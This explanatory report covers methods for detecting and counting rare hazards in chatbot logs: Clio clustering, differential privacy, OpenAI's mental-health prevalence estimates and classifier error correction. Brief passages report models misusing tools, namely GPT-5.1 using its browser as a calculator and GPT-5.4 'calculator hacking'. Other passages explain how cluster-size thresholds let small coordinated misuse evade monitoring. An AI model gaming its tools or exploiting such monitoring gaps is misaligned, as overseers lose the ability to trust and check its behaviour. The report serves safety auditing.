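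Seeding is also limited to hazards that someone has already named, however good the list of seed words. It can find more cases of those hazards and may reveal unfamiliar words for them. But nobody would have seeded a topic with "calculator" before OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.1 was using its browser as one. Word networks and diversified batches could still find a hazard that nobody has named.

### How rare the test themes were

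None of these tests of rare-topic models used chatbot logs, and their rare themes were common by the standards of chatbot hazards.

| Method | Texts | Small theme in the test | Share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Network Topic Model | Weibo posts | Flight MH370, fewest posts it always found | 0.3% |
| Word Network Topic Model | News articles | Cars | 1.0% |
| 2022 rare-topic model | Web snippets | Each rare subject | 1.6% |
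| Diversified batches | Synthetic documents | Documents about topics 4 and 5 | 2.8% |
| Constrained factorisation | YouTube comments with inserted words | Each inserted theme, on average | 0.6% |
| Asymmetric allocation | UN speeches | Democracy | 3.6% |

The scarce topics in two of the 2023 study's collections, one of tweets and one of news items, also averaged about 0.3%. Some individual topics may have been much smaller, but the published scores combine them all. Zuo and colleagues tried adding only ten posts about MH370, or one in a thousand, but the word network didn't find the topic every time unless there were at least 30.

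In de Wynter's ChatGPT sample, perhaps one conversation in 5,000 contained explicit suicidal thoughts, making them 15 times rarer than the hardest case that the word network handled reliably. Unsafe help with self-harm is about 80 times rarer among GPT-5.4's replies. An auditor could close some of that gap by screening conversations with a classifier before fitting the topic model. Suicidal thoughts would need to be about 15 times as common in the screened collection as in the original log to reach the range where these repairs have been shown to work.

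## Clio: Anthropic's clustering of Claude conversations

In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues published an unusually full description of Clio, Anthropic's system for clustering conversations with Claude. Clio uses ordinary k-means, without any of the adjustments for small themes described in the previous section. But Anthropic uses it to search for misuse, so its record is good evidence of what plain clustering can find in a chatbot's logs and what it misses.

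### From a conversation to a point on a map

Clio clusters short descriptions of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a set of questions about each conversation. Each answer is called a "facet". One facet states the user's overall request in at most two sentences, another names the language, and another rates how concerning the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.
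2. Clio embeds one of the written facets, such as the request, and groups the embeddings with k-means.
3. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random descriptions from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a two-sentence summary and a short name for the cluster.
4. The same model proposes broader categories for neighbouring clusters, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. Repeating this step produces a hierarchy, with a few dozen categories at the top and thousands of clusters at the bottom.
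5. Analysts browse the hierarchy as a tree or a two-dimensional map. They can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language, or by how often Claude refused.

The question in step 1 largely determines which hazards the later steps can show. If the facet is the user's request, a hint of suicide in a request for help with a cover letter may be lost before clustering begins. However, the model is instructed to give specifics about potentially harmful conversations. Reviewers checked 200 summaries, half of them from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged 96% accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests but typically kept the more harmful ones, a bias that would help an auditor.

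Tamkin and colleagues tried other clustering methods but kept k-means, because types of conversation blend into one another. They adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the sample. They keep the values secret because anyone who knew k could work out how small coordinated misuse would have to be to escape notice by not forming its own cluster.

### What the accuracy test covered

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices. Describing the conversations accounts for $45 of this, because no other step reads every conversation. Labelling the clusters costs $3.75 and building the hierarchy costs $0.06. At that rate, processing two million conversations would cost about $976. A sample of that size is almost certain to contain at least ten cases of a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, so money is not the main obstacle to finding rare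 hazards with Clio.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theology. Clio clustered the chats without knowing the topics. It was then given the list of topics and matched each cluster to the closest one. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

The appendix describes the test set as evenly divided among 15 languages, with between 1,243 and 1,357 chats in each. It shows topic sizes only in a chart, but the topics averaged 974 chats each, or 5% of the set. The researchers ran a second test on 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, where accuracy fell to 84%. One of these topics, academic cheating, had 763 chats, or 3.9%, which is almost 200 times as common as a hazard that occurs in one conversation in 5,000.

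A hazard that rare would appear in about four chats in a set of this size, and misplacing all four would lower the accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The 94% accuracy is therefore good evidence that Clio measures common themes well in many languages, but almost no evidence of how well it measures rare ones.

Giving Clio the correct list of topics also made the test easier than real use. When the researchers ran Clio without the list, they judged most of the categories it created sensible, but it put many of the geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". If this can happen to a topic with hundreds of chats, it can certainly happen to a handful of unusual conversations.

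### Privacy and the minimum cluster size

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the model that describes each conversation to leave out names, places and other identifying details. It then discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that labels the remaining clusters must also leave out private information, and a final model reads the labels and removes any cluster that could still identify someone.

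In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first layer, and none of the final cluster summaries contained such information. These judgements came from a language model that had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

Clio's minimum cluster size removes the small clusters that a search for rare hazards needs to find. Anthropic does not give the minimum in its description of the system, and its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes the requirement as "a meaningful diversity of users". If the minimum were 25 accounts and 20 people asked how to take a veterinary sedative, Clio would discard their cluster.

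These people often would not have a cluster of their own to be discarded, because k-means tends to merge small groups with larger neighbours. Suppose ten dangerous conversations end up in a cluster of 500. The labelling model is given 50 descriptions chosen at random, so there is a 35% chance that the sample includes none of the ten and a 93% chance that it includes at most two. The model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the descriptions "rather than reflecting only one or two".

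### What the safety runs found

For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check. Staff can trace the results to individual accounts, so only a few authorised employees may see them. Dropping the minimum reveals small clusters if k-means has formed them, but it doesn't help staff find ten harmful conversations that k-means has placed in a cluster of 500.

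Tamkin and colleagues report three kinds of abuse that Clio uncovered:

- Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, to produce spam. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself.
- Many accounts were using an identical, complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic removed them because they were coordinated, since it does not usually ban an account for a single violation of this kind.
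- Several accounts with heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

Clustering suits these cases because many conversations or accounts behaved alike. It has an advantage over a classifier that reads one conversation at a time, since the spam was recognisable as abuse only when someone saw the accounts together. Some abusers varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but their requests were close enough in meaning to be grouped in the same cluster.

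People in danger seldom coordinate, and the request facet would spread users with suicidal thoughts across the subjects they asked about. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio does not help to find rare patterns, even when the consequences could be severe, as with one isolated case of extreme misuse. They also acknowledge that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, then clustered conversations in which Claude had done so and used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Before the US elections that year, it had Claude pick out conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, and clustered those. Most clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Others led Anthropic to run Clio again, do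 some manual review and remove accounts, mostly for producing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

Because the analysts selected conversations before clustering them, programming did not take up clusters that could have gone to politics. But the analysts had to know already that elections or computer use was worth examining. A harm that was rare among the political conversations could still have gone unnoticed inside a larger political cluster.

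### Using clusters to check safety classifiers

Anthropic's safety classifiers flag conversations that may break its rules. To find the classifiers' blind spots, Tamkin and colleagues clustered a random sample of 500,000 conversations and compared the share of each cluster that the classifiers flagged with Claude's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how concerning those conversations were. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other, but the clusters where the two disagreed were more useful for finding blind spots.

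| Type of conversation | Problem with the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Job applications and CVs | False alarms, perhaps because CVs contain personal details |
| Programming questions related to security | False alarms |
| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons | False alarms |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| An uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence | 60% flagged |
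| Unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes | 31% flagged |

This is a sensible way to audit a classifier. It needs no labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes, but it does need a trustworthy second set of ratings. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as the truth for this comparison. On 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ones. That is good agreement, but Claude and the classifiers could still both rate a dangerous conversation as harmless, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

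Averaging ratings within a cluster also hides rare errors. If ten of the 500 conversations in a cluster deserve a rating of 5 and the rest a 1, the cluster's average is 1.08. The researchers left clusters with an average below 1.75 out of the published chart to keep it readable, so the dangerous conversations would have to make up about 19% of this cluster before it appeared there. An analyst looking for rare hazards would do better to cluster only the conversations rated 5.

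### What cluster summaries can leak

Lowering the minimum cluster size would reveal more rare themes but would also increase the risk to the people in small clusters. Mehta (2026) measured one form of that risk in *CanaryBench* by planting "canaries", unique strings such as invented email addresses, in artificial conversations and checking whether they reappeared in published summaries. The test, which did not use Clio, clustered 3,000 conversations on 24 topics by their words and quoted examples from each cluster in its summaries.

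Canaries leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. The leaks stopped when Mehta published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and removed strings that looked like email addresses, telephone numbers or canaries. He applied the two measures together, so the test did not measure their separate effects. Removing strings that looked like canaries would alone have stopped most of the leaks. Anthropic instructs Clio's models not to quote names or addresses, so Clio should leak far less often than the unprotected summaries did.

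The two measures reduced the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, but the 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the canaries. If the canaries were evenly spread, those clusters had about ten conversations each. A minimum of 25 can therefore remove a large share of the themes but only a small share of the conversations. Some of the missing clusters were probably fragments of larger topics, since there were more clusters than topics.

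Mehta gives the example of a cluster with five conversations. If its summary includes an identifying detail, the detail belongs to one of at most five people, and anyone who recognises it also learns what that person was discussing. He recommends higher minimum cluster sizes for sensitive subjects such as mental health. This is reasonable for published results, but it would hide more clusters on the subjects a safety team has most reason to examine.

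Instructions to a language model may not be enough to prevent leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that a local copy of Clio could reveal private medical details from artificial chats, and that its automated privacy check missed the leaks.

### A five-person cluster under differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such instructions with a mathematical guarantee. It requires that adding or removing one record should barely change the probability of any published result. If D and D′ are two collections that differ by one conversation, a method M satisfies it when, for every set of possible results E,

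P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. When ε is 1 and δ is 0, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Methods achieve this privacy by adding random noise.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a system like Clio, built at Google, that provides this guarantee. It adds noise when placing the cluster centres and again when counting the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is below a threshold. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each cluster's label from the top keywords alone.

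Suppose five people ask about the veterinary sedative, in one conversation each, and the clustering has given them their own group. The noise added to the group's size is a whole number x with probability

P(x) = ((1 − e^−ε) / (1 + e^−ε)) × e^(−ε|x|)

With ε at 1, the value that Liu and colleagues used for cluster sizes, the noise is zero 46% of the time and between −2 and 2 about 93% of the time. If the true size is n and the threshold is τ, which is at least n, the group passes with probability

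e^(−ε(τ − n)) / (1 + e^−ε)

| True size of the group | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 73% | 0.5% | 1 in 660 million |
| 4 people | 27% | 0.2% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Nobody | 0.5% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 98 billion |

*Chance that the group passes the size check, with ε at 1.*

With a threshold of 5, the group passes 73% of the time if all five people are in the data and 27% of the time if one of them is missing. The ratio is exactly e, as the guarantee allows. Someone who sees the group published cannot be sure that any particular person is in it. But a threshold this low also lets through about five of every 1,000 empty groups, which Urania labels with random keywords. A threshold of 25 prevents this but almost certainly removes the real group. A minimum of 25 without noise would have removed it too, so the noise in the size count is not the auditor's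 biggest problem.

The keyword step does more damage. Suppose the group passes and all five conversations have the keyword "sedative" and no other. Because a conversation may contribute up to five keywords, Urania divides the ε for keywords by five. At the strictest setting in the experiments, this leaves 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 7. About 33 of the 199 keywords the group didn't use would then get a noisy count above 5 by chance, and the label would most likely describe something unrelated. At the weakest setting, the expected number of such keywords is only 0.4, and "sedative" would usually have the highest count.

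This assumes that "sedative" is on the list. A list of 200 keywords covering all of a chatbot's conversations has little room for rare subjects. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and the conversation ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suggest that "Russian" may have been missing from the list.

The researchers also tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics in ordinary summaries appeared in the private ones.

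| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 90.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to about 300 at the strictest. Between the two weakest settings, it fell by only 11%, while topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not determine which. Rare subjects are likely candidates, because a cluster centre placed with noise is more likely to miss a small group than a large one.

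Language models comparing the summaries preferred the private ones 62–70% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because both kinds scored below 1.4 out of 5 when a model rated them separately, and a broad label can look adequate when the judge isn't checking for anything specific. The privacy guarantee also covers only single conversations, so someone who contributes 50 gets much weaker protection.

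Google has since used the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) describes Urania as a way to analyse the text of users' prompts without exposing individuals. Viral trends suit this method because they involve many people doing similar things.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tried to recover some of the missing categories. A language model first proposes categories from the data, and their system keeps those whose noisy counts pass a threshold. They acknowledge that this misses rare categories, especially when the analyst asks many questions. For instance, five questions at three levels of detail divide the privacy budget 15 ways and make the noise almost four times as large, which raises the threshold by a similar factor. Another model then suggests more categories from general knowledge, and the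 system sorts the conversations again with the longer list.

This could put self-harm on the list even if too few conversations mention it to pass the threshold. But like seed words, it extends the search only to hazards that a person or, in this case, a language model can anticipate.

### Clio since 2024

According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and Anthropic has begun to let outsiders use it. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR have each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only clusters and counts. When the clusters reveal misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its safety staff.

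The trial showed that the results depended heavily on how a question was worded. The outside teams first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations behind each cluster. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, where nobody outside Anthropic could check the conversations. In one case, Anthropic withheld all the answers to a question because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the descriptions misleading.

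Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not consider this a breach of privacy, but as a precaution it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster "substantially" in future studies.

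Any substantial increase in the minimum number of users per cluster will remove some rare themes that the present rule allows. A hazard that occurs in one conversation in 5,000 would appear about 50 times in a study of 250,000. If every case came from a different user and k-means grouped them perfectly, the cluster would be kept under a hypothetical minimum of 25 users but removed under a minimum of 100.

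Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities. Merging keeps more conversations in the results, but it can put a rare harmful activity under the same label as a harmless one. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics.

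Labels can also overstate harm. The prompts that build the hierarchy slightly favour names that clearly describe harm, and Claude tends to find a problem when asked for one. For example, it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Labels often emphasise the most concerning conversations in a cluster, which may occasionally bring a rare hazard to an analyst's attention. But this also makes ordinary clusters look worse than they are, so a cluster's size is then a poor measure of how common the harm is.

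For this reason, Anthropic strongly advises against using the clusters to estimate how common harms are. It recommends counting with classifiers and using clusters to see what each category contains. Researchers who ask about problems should allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or use a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

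## OpenAI's counts of suicide risk, psychosis and emotional reliance

Anthropic recommends classifiers for counting harms, and in October 2025 OpenAI published three counts of this kind. Unlike in topic modelling, someone defines the hazard first, and a classifier then checks every message for it, whatever the subject, so the hazard can't get lost in a larger theme. A request for help with a cover letter counts if the classifier detects a hint of suicide in it. But when a hazard is rare, the classifier's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

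### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI published the counts in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had written detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to each problem and had outside clinicians review them. It gave each estimate as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

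| Hazard | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | Not given |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Not given | – | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

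The user counts are based on 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI announced that month and that KGO-TV's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* used. Some users show signs of more than one problem, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Depending on the overlap, the three counts together cover between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people in distress also write about other things. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the average weekly user sends about 22 messages a week. The estimates imply that users who show signs of psychosis or mania send an average of about three messages a week with those signs, and that users with heightened attachment send about four that show it. This calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two suicide figures use different definitions.

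Heightened emotional attachment is as rare among ChatGPT's users as explicit suicidal planning, although companionship is a leading theme on companion apps and in forums about chatbot addiction. OpenAI's study of ordinary use drew on 1.58 million messages. If 0.03% of them showed heightened attachment, that would be about 470 messages. These could form a cluster if they resembled one another, but people also express attachment in the middle of conversations about work or dinner.

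OpenAI did not revise these shares in its 2026 posts on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users above 900 million in February. 0.15% of that would be more than 1.35 million people, but there is no particular reason to think the shares stayed the same.

### What the definitions include

The KGO-TV headline is broader than OpenAI's definition. A student who asks about suicide in *Hamlet* is talking to ChatGPT about suicide without showing any intent. Someone with passing suicidal thoughts and no plan might send messages that count towards the 0.05% of messages without being counted in the 0.15% of users.

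The counts for the other two categories also depend on OpenAI's definitions. Its mental health guide covers isolated delusions as a less severe sign, but the published estimate is for possible emergencies. OpenAI did not count depression separately because it considered that its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form. For emotional reliance, OpenAI looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who chats with ChatGPT every evening and still sees friends should not count, but a classifier limited to the chats may have no evidence of those friends.

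Even clinicians disagree about such conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, and agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people who each approved half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and relative to that baseline the clinicians were about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. These figures concern ChatGPT's responses, not users' messages, and do not measure the error in the counts, but deciding whether a stranger's message shows possible mania seems unlikely to be much easier.

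Even a high rate of agreement would not show that clinicians identify the same people as suicidal when nearly everyone is a clear negative. If two clinicians each identified 15 of 10,000 users as suicidal, but only eight users were on both lists, they would agree on about 99.86% of the users and report the same prevalence, 0.15%. Almost half the users on each list would still be missing from the other.

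OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour change. A future estimate of 0.3% could therefore mean that twice as many users were suicidal, that OpenAI had broadened the definition, or that the classifier had become better at finding cases.

The post also contains test scores that readers could mistake for rates in ordinary use. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% with the update. For emotional reliance, it rose from 50% to 97%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. The old model's low scores are therefore partly due to how OpenAI chose the cases. OpenAI also estimated that poor responses to mental-health conversations fell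 by 65% in live traffic. This is closer to what a user would experience, but the estimate depends on detecting those rare conversations.

### Why most of a good classifier's flags can be wrong

Psychosis and mania occur in 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000. Suppose a classifier has 95% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. In a million messages, it would find 95 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags would be real, a precision of about 9%.

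The general formula, which appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, is

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the prevalence and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Prevalence | Precision, f = 1% | Precision, f = 0.1% | Precision, f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 12% | 59% | 93% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 22% | 74% |
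| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 49% |

*All figures assume 95% recall.*

OpenAI makes the same point with a medical comparison. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, but it did not publish its classifiers' error rates.

The published shares limit how high the false-alarm rate could be. If 0.01% is the share of messages that the classifier flagged, its false-alarm rate cannot be much above 0.01%, because a much higher rate would produce more false alarms than there were flagged messages. If OpenAI corrected the share for errors before publishing it, the rate could be higher. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it did.

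Counting users is harder than counting messages, because each user gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. With 22 messages a week and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2.2% of harmless users would get at least one false flag, nearly 15 times the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. To keep wrongly flagged users below 0.15%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about one message in 15,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a few people, such as novelists who write bleak scenes, probably receive many of the false flags, which reduces the number of users affected. OpenAI may also have classified whole conversations or required several signs before counting anyone.

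False alarms also take up reviewers' time. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 2.5 million false flags daily. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the workload, but more people in danger would go unnoticed. ChatGPT's parental controls include safety notifications to parents, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports evidence that the safeguards had not worked as intended.

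### Correcting a count for known errors

Low precision is a serious problem for individual alerts, but a count can survive it if the analyst knows how often the classifier is wrong. The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The share of messages that a classifier flags, q, consists of real cases and false alarms:

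q = recall × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for the true prevalence gives

p = (q − f) / (recall − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that grade text and estimates the two error rates from human-labelled examples.

In the example above, the classifier flags 0.1095% of messages. Subtracting the false-alarm rate of 0.1% leaves 0.0095%, and dividing by 0.949 gives the correct answer, 0.01%. But because the flagged share and the false-alarm rate are nearly equal, a slight error in the false-alarm rate changes the answer greatly.

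| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.080% | 0.031% |
| 0.090% | 0.021% |
| 0.100% | 0.010% |
| 0.105% | 0.005% |
| 0.110% | −0.0005% |

*The classifier flags 0.1095% of messages and has 95% recall.*

Assuming a false-alarm rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% doubles the estimate. The analyst would have to assume a recall of 48% instead of 95% to have the same effect.

The last row gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the estimator for often producing such results and for treating the error rates as known exactly. The second criticism is fair for much of the estimator's use but less so for the method itself, since Rogan and Gladen also gave a formula for the extra uncertainty from estimating those rates.

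That uncertainty can be very large. Edwards and colleagues analyze a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study found one false positive among 32 women without HIV. Correcting for that false-positive rate of about 3% lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from having tested only 32 women without HIV.

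A chatbot company can label many more than 32 messages, but it also needs far greater accuracy. If staff checked 10,000 harmless messages and found ten false alarms, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to 0.065%, and the upper end is more than six times the true figure. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.005 percentage points would take about 1.5 million labelled messages, and the corrected prevalence would still be uncertain by about half its value.

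The labelled messages must also resemble the ones in the log. A false-alarm rate measured on deliberately difficult examples would probably be too high for ordinary traffic, and one measured on last year's traffic may no longer apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that analysts who switch to grading a different model can reuse the judge's error rates only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's output. Those rates could easily change if a new version of ChatGPT responds differently to distress.

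Low recall is a problem even without false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge that detected only about a fifth of the known types of defect in conversations with a transaction agent. It flagged nothing in one part of the data, which could have contained many defects or none. If OpenAI's classifiers miss most implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, the 0.05% could be a large undercount, and OpenAI could not discover this by checking the flagged messages alone.

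### Checking flags and searching the remainder

Having people check the flagged messages is more efficient. If they review 1,000 flags and find 87 real cases, precision is 8.7%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The classifier flagged 0.1095% of messages, so multiplying the two gives the share of all messages that are correctly flagged cases, which is 0.0095%, plus or minus 0.002 percentage points. These 1,000 labels correct for false alarms better than a million labelled harmless messages would. The number of cases the classifier missed among the unflagged messages still has to be estimated.

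Rafe and Das (2026) show how this can work in *Counting the Uncounted*, which counts pregnancies in 5,018,079 police reports of road crashes in Texas. The report form has no field for pregnancy. A word search picked out 6,840 reports, and a language model that returns only probabilities confirmed 5,333 of them. The model then read 499,306 of the remaining reports, about a tenth, to estimate how many pregnancies the word search had missed. People checked a sample without seeing the model's answers. After correction, the estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577.

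The true share was about one report in 920. If the researchers had run a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on every report, it would have produced about 5,000 false alarms. The word search instead produced a small group of reports, 78% of which were real cases. It worked so well because police officers describe pregnancy in a few predictable words. There is no similarly short list of words for suicidal intent, so a screen for it would miss more cases, and the search of the remainder would have to find more of them.

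The Texas count also misses pregnant drivers whose pregnancy officers did not record, and no correction for classifier errors can fix this. Based on birth records, Rafe and Das estimate that the reports mention at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers expected in any year's crashes. Officers recorded pregnancy mainly when it mattered at the scene, and mentions were strongly associated with injury to the driver. OpenAI likewise counts only what people type. Its figures omit a user who plans suicide but gives no sign of it to ChatGPT, and may include someone who is describing a fictional character or a friend.

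### Risk that appears only across several messages

Some signs of danger appear only across several messages. A user might write on Monday that nobody would miss them and on Thursday, in a new conversation, ask how to make a will. The second message is ordinary by itself, so the classifier would need access to the first to detect the risk.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

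In tests that imitated long, high-risk conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary could carry a false alarm into the next conversation.

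The post contains no new estimate of how many users are at risk. Using such summaries to count them would probably raise the count even if users had not changed, because the classifier would recognise cases it previously missed. Following users over time is even more important for detecting emotional reliance than for detecting suicide risk. "You're the only one I can talk to" may be a passing remark, and withdrawal from friends over several months can be detected only by following the same user. SimSimi's researchers worked with isolated extracts, so they could not do this. OpenAI can follow users over time, but it has to store sensitive notes about people in distress to do so.

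### Estimating behaviour too rare to count

A model's failures can be even rarer than its users' distress. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events nobody saw during development can become frequent at the scale of public use. If ChatGPT wrote 2.5 billion replies a day, a failure that occurred once in ten million replies would happen about 250 times a day.

OpenAI can estimate rates as low as about one in 200,000 messages by rerunning past conversations with a new model, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the later rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

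The good predictions are also weaker evidence than they look, because Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders before and after release. If a grader wrongly flagged three in every 100,000 harmless replies, it would do so both times, and the prediction would appear accurate even if the behaviour never occurred. This matters most for the rarest behaviours, where false flags could make up most of the measured rate.

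For rarer failures, they suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the imbalance. If risky conversations make up a share w of the log, the overall rate is

p = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₀

where p₁ is the failure rate in risky conversations and p₀ is the rate in all others. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and an analyst tests 10,000 from each group. Twenty failures in the risky group would contribute 0.002% to the overall rate. But finding no failures in the other group would only show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below about 0.03%. The possible contribution from apparently safe conversations is then about 15 times the measured contribution from risky ones. The analyst has to assume that almost no failures occur outside the risky group, or test a great many more conversations there.

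Another technique breaks a tiny probability into several larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and create variations on them that are at least as extreme. They repeat this until enough responses pass the threshold of interest. If an analyst keeps the most extreme 10% in each of four rounds and 20% of the final set passes the threshold, the estimate is

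0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002

or one in 50,000. With 200 prompts in each set, this takes about 1,000 responses, while direct sampling would need 50,000 to find one case on average.

The researchers tested the method on very long responses from ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on repetitive responses from the open-weight models. Length and repetition both vary by degrees, so the method can approach the extreme cases gradually. Unsafe help with suicide may not vary in this way, and a severity rating with only a few levels, like the one in Anthropic's disempowerment study, would provide only rough steps at best. The estimates also apply only to artificial prompts, which the researchers generate by converting random numbers into words. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use, and the estimates changed considerably when they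 generated the prompts with a different language model.

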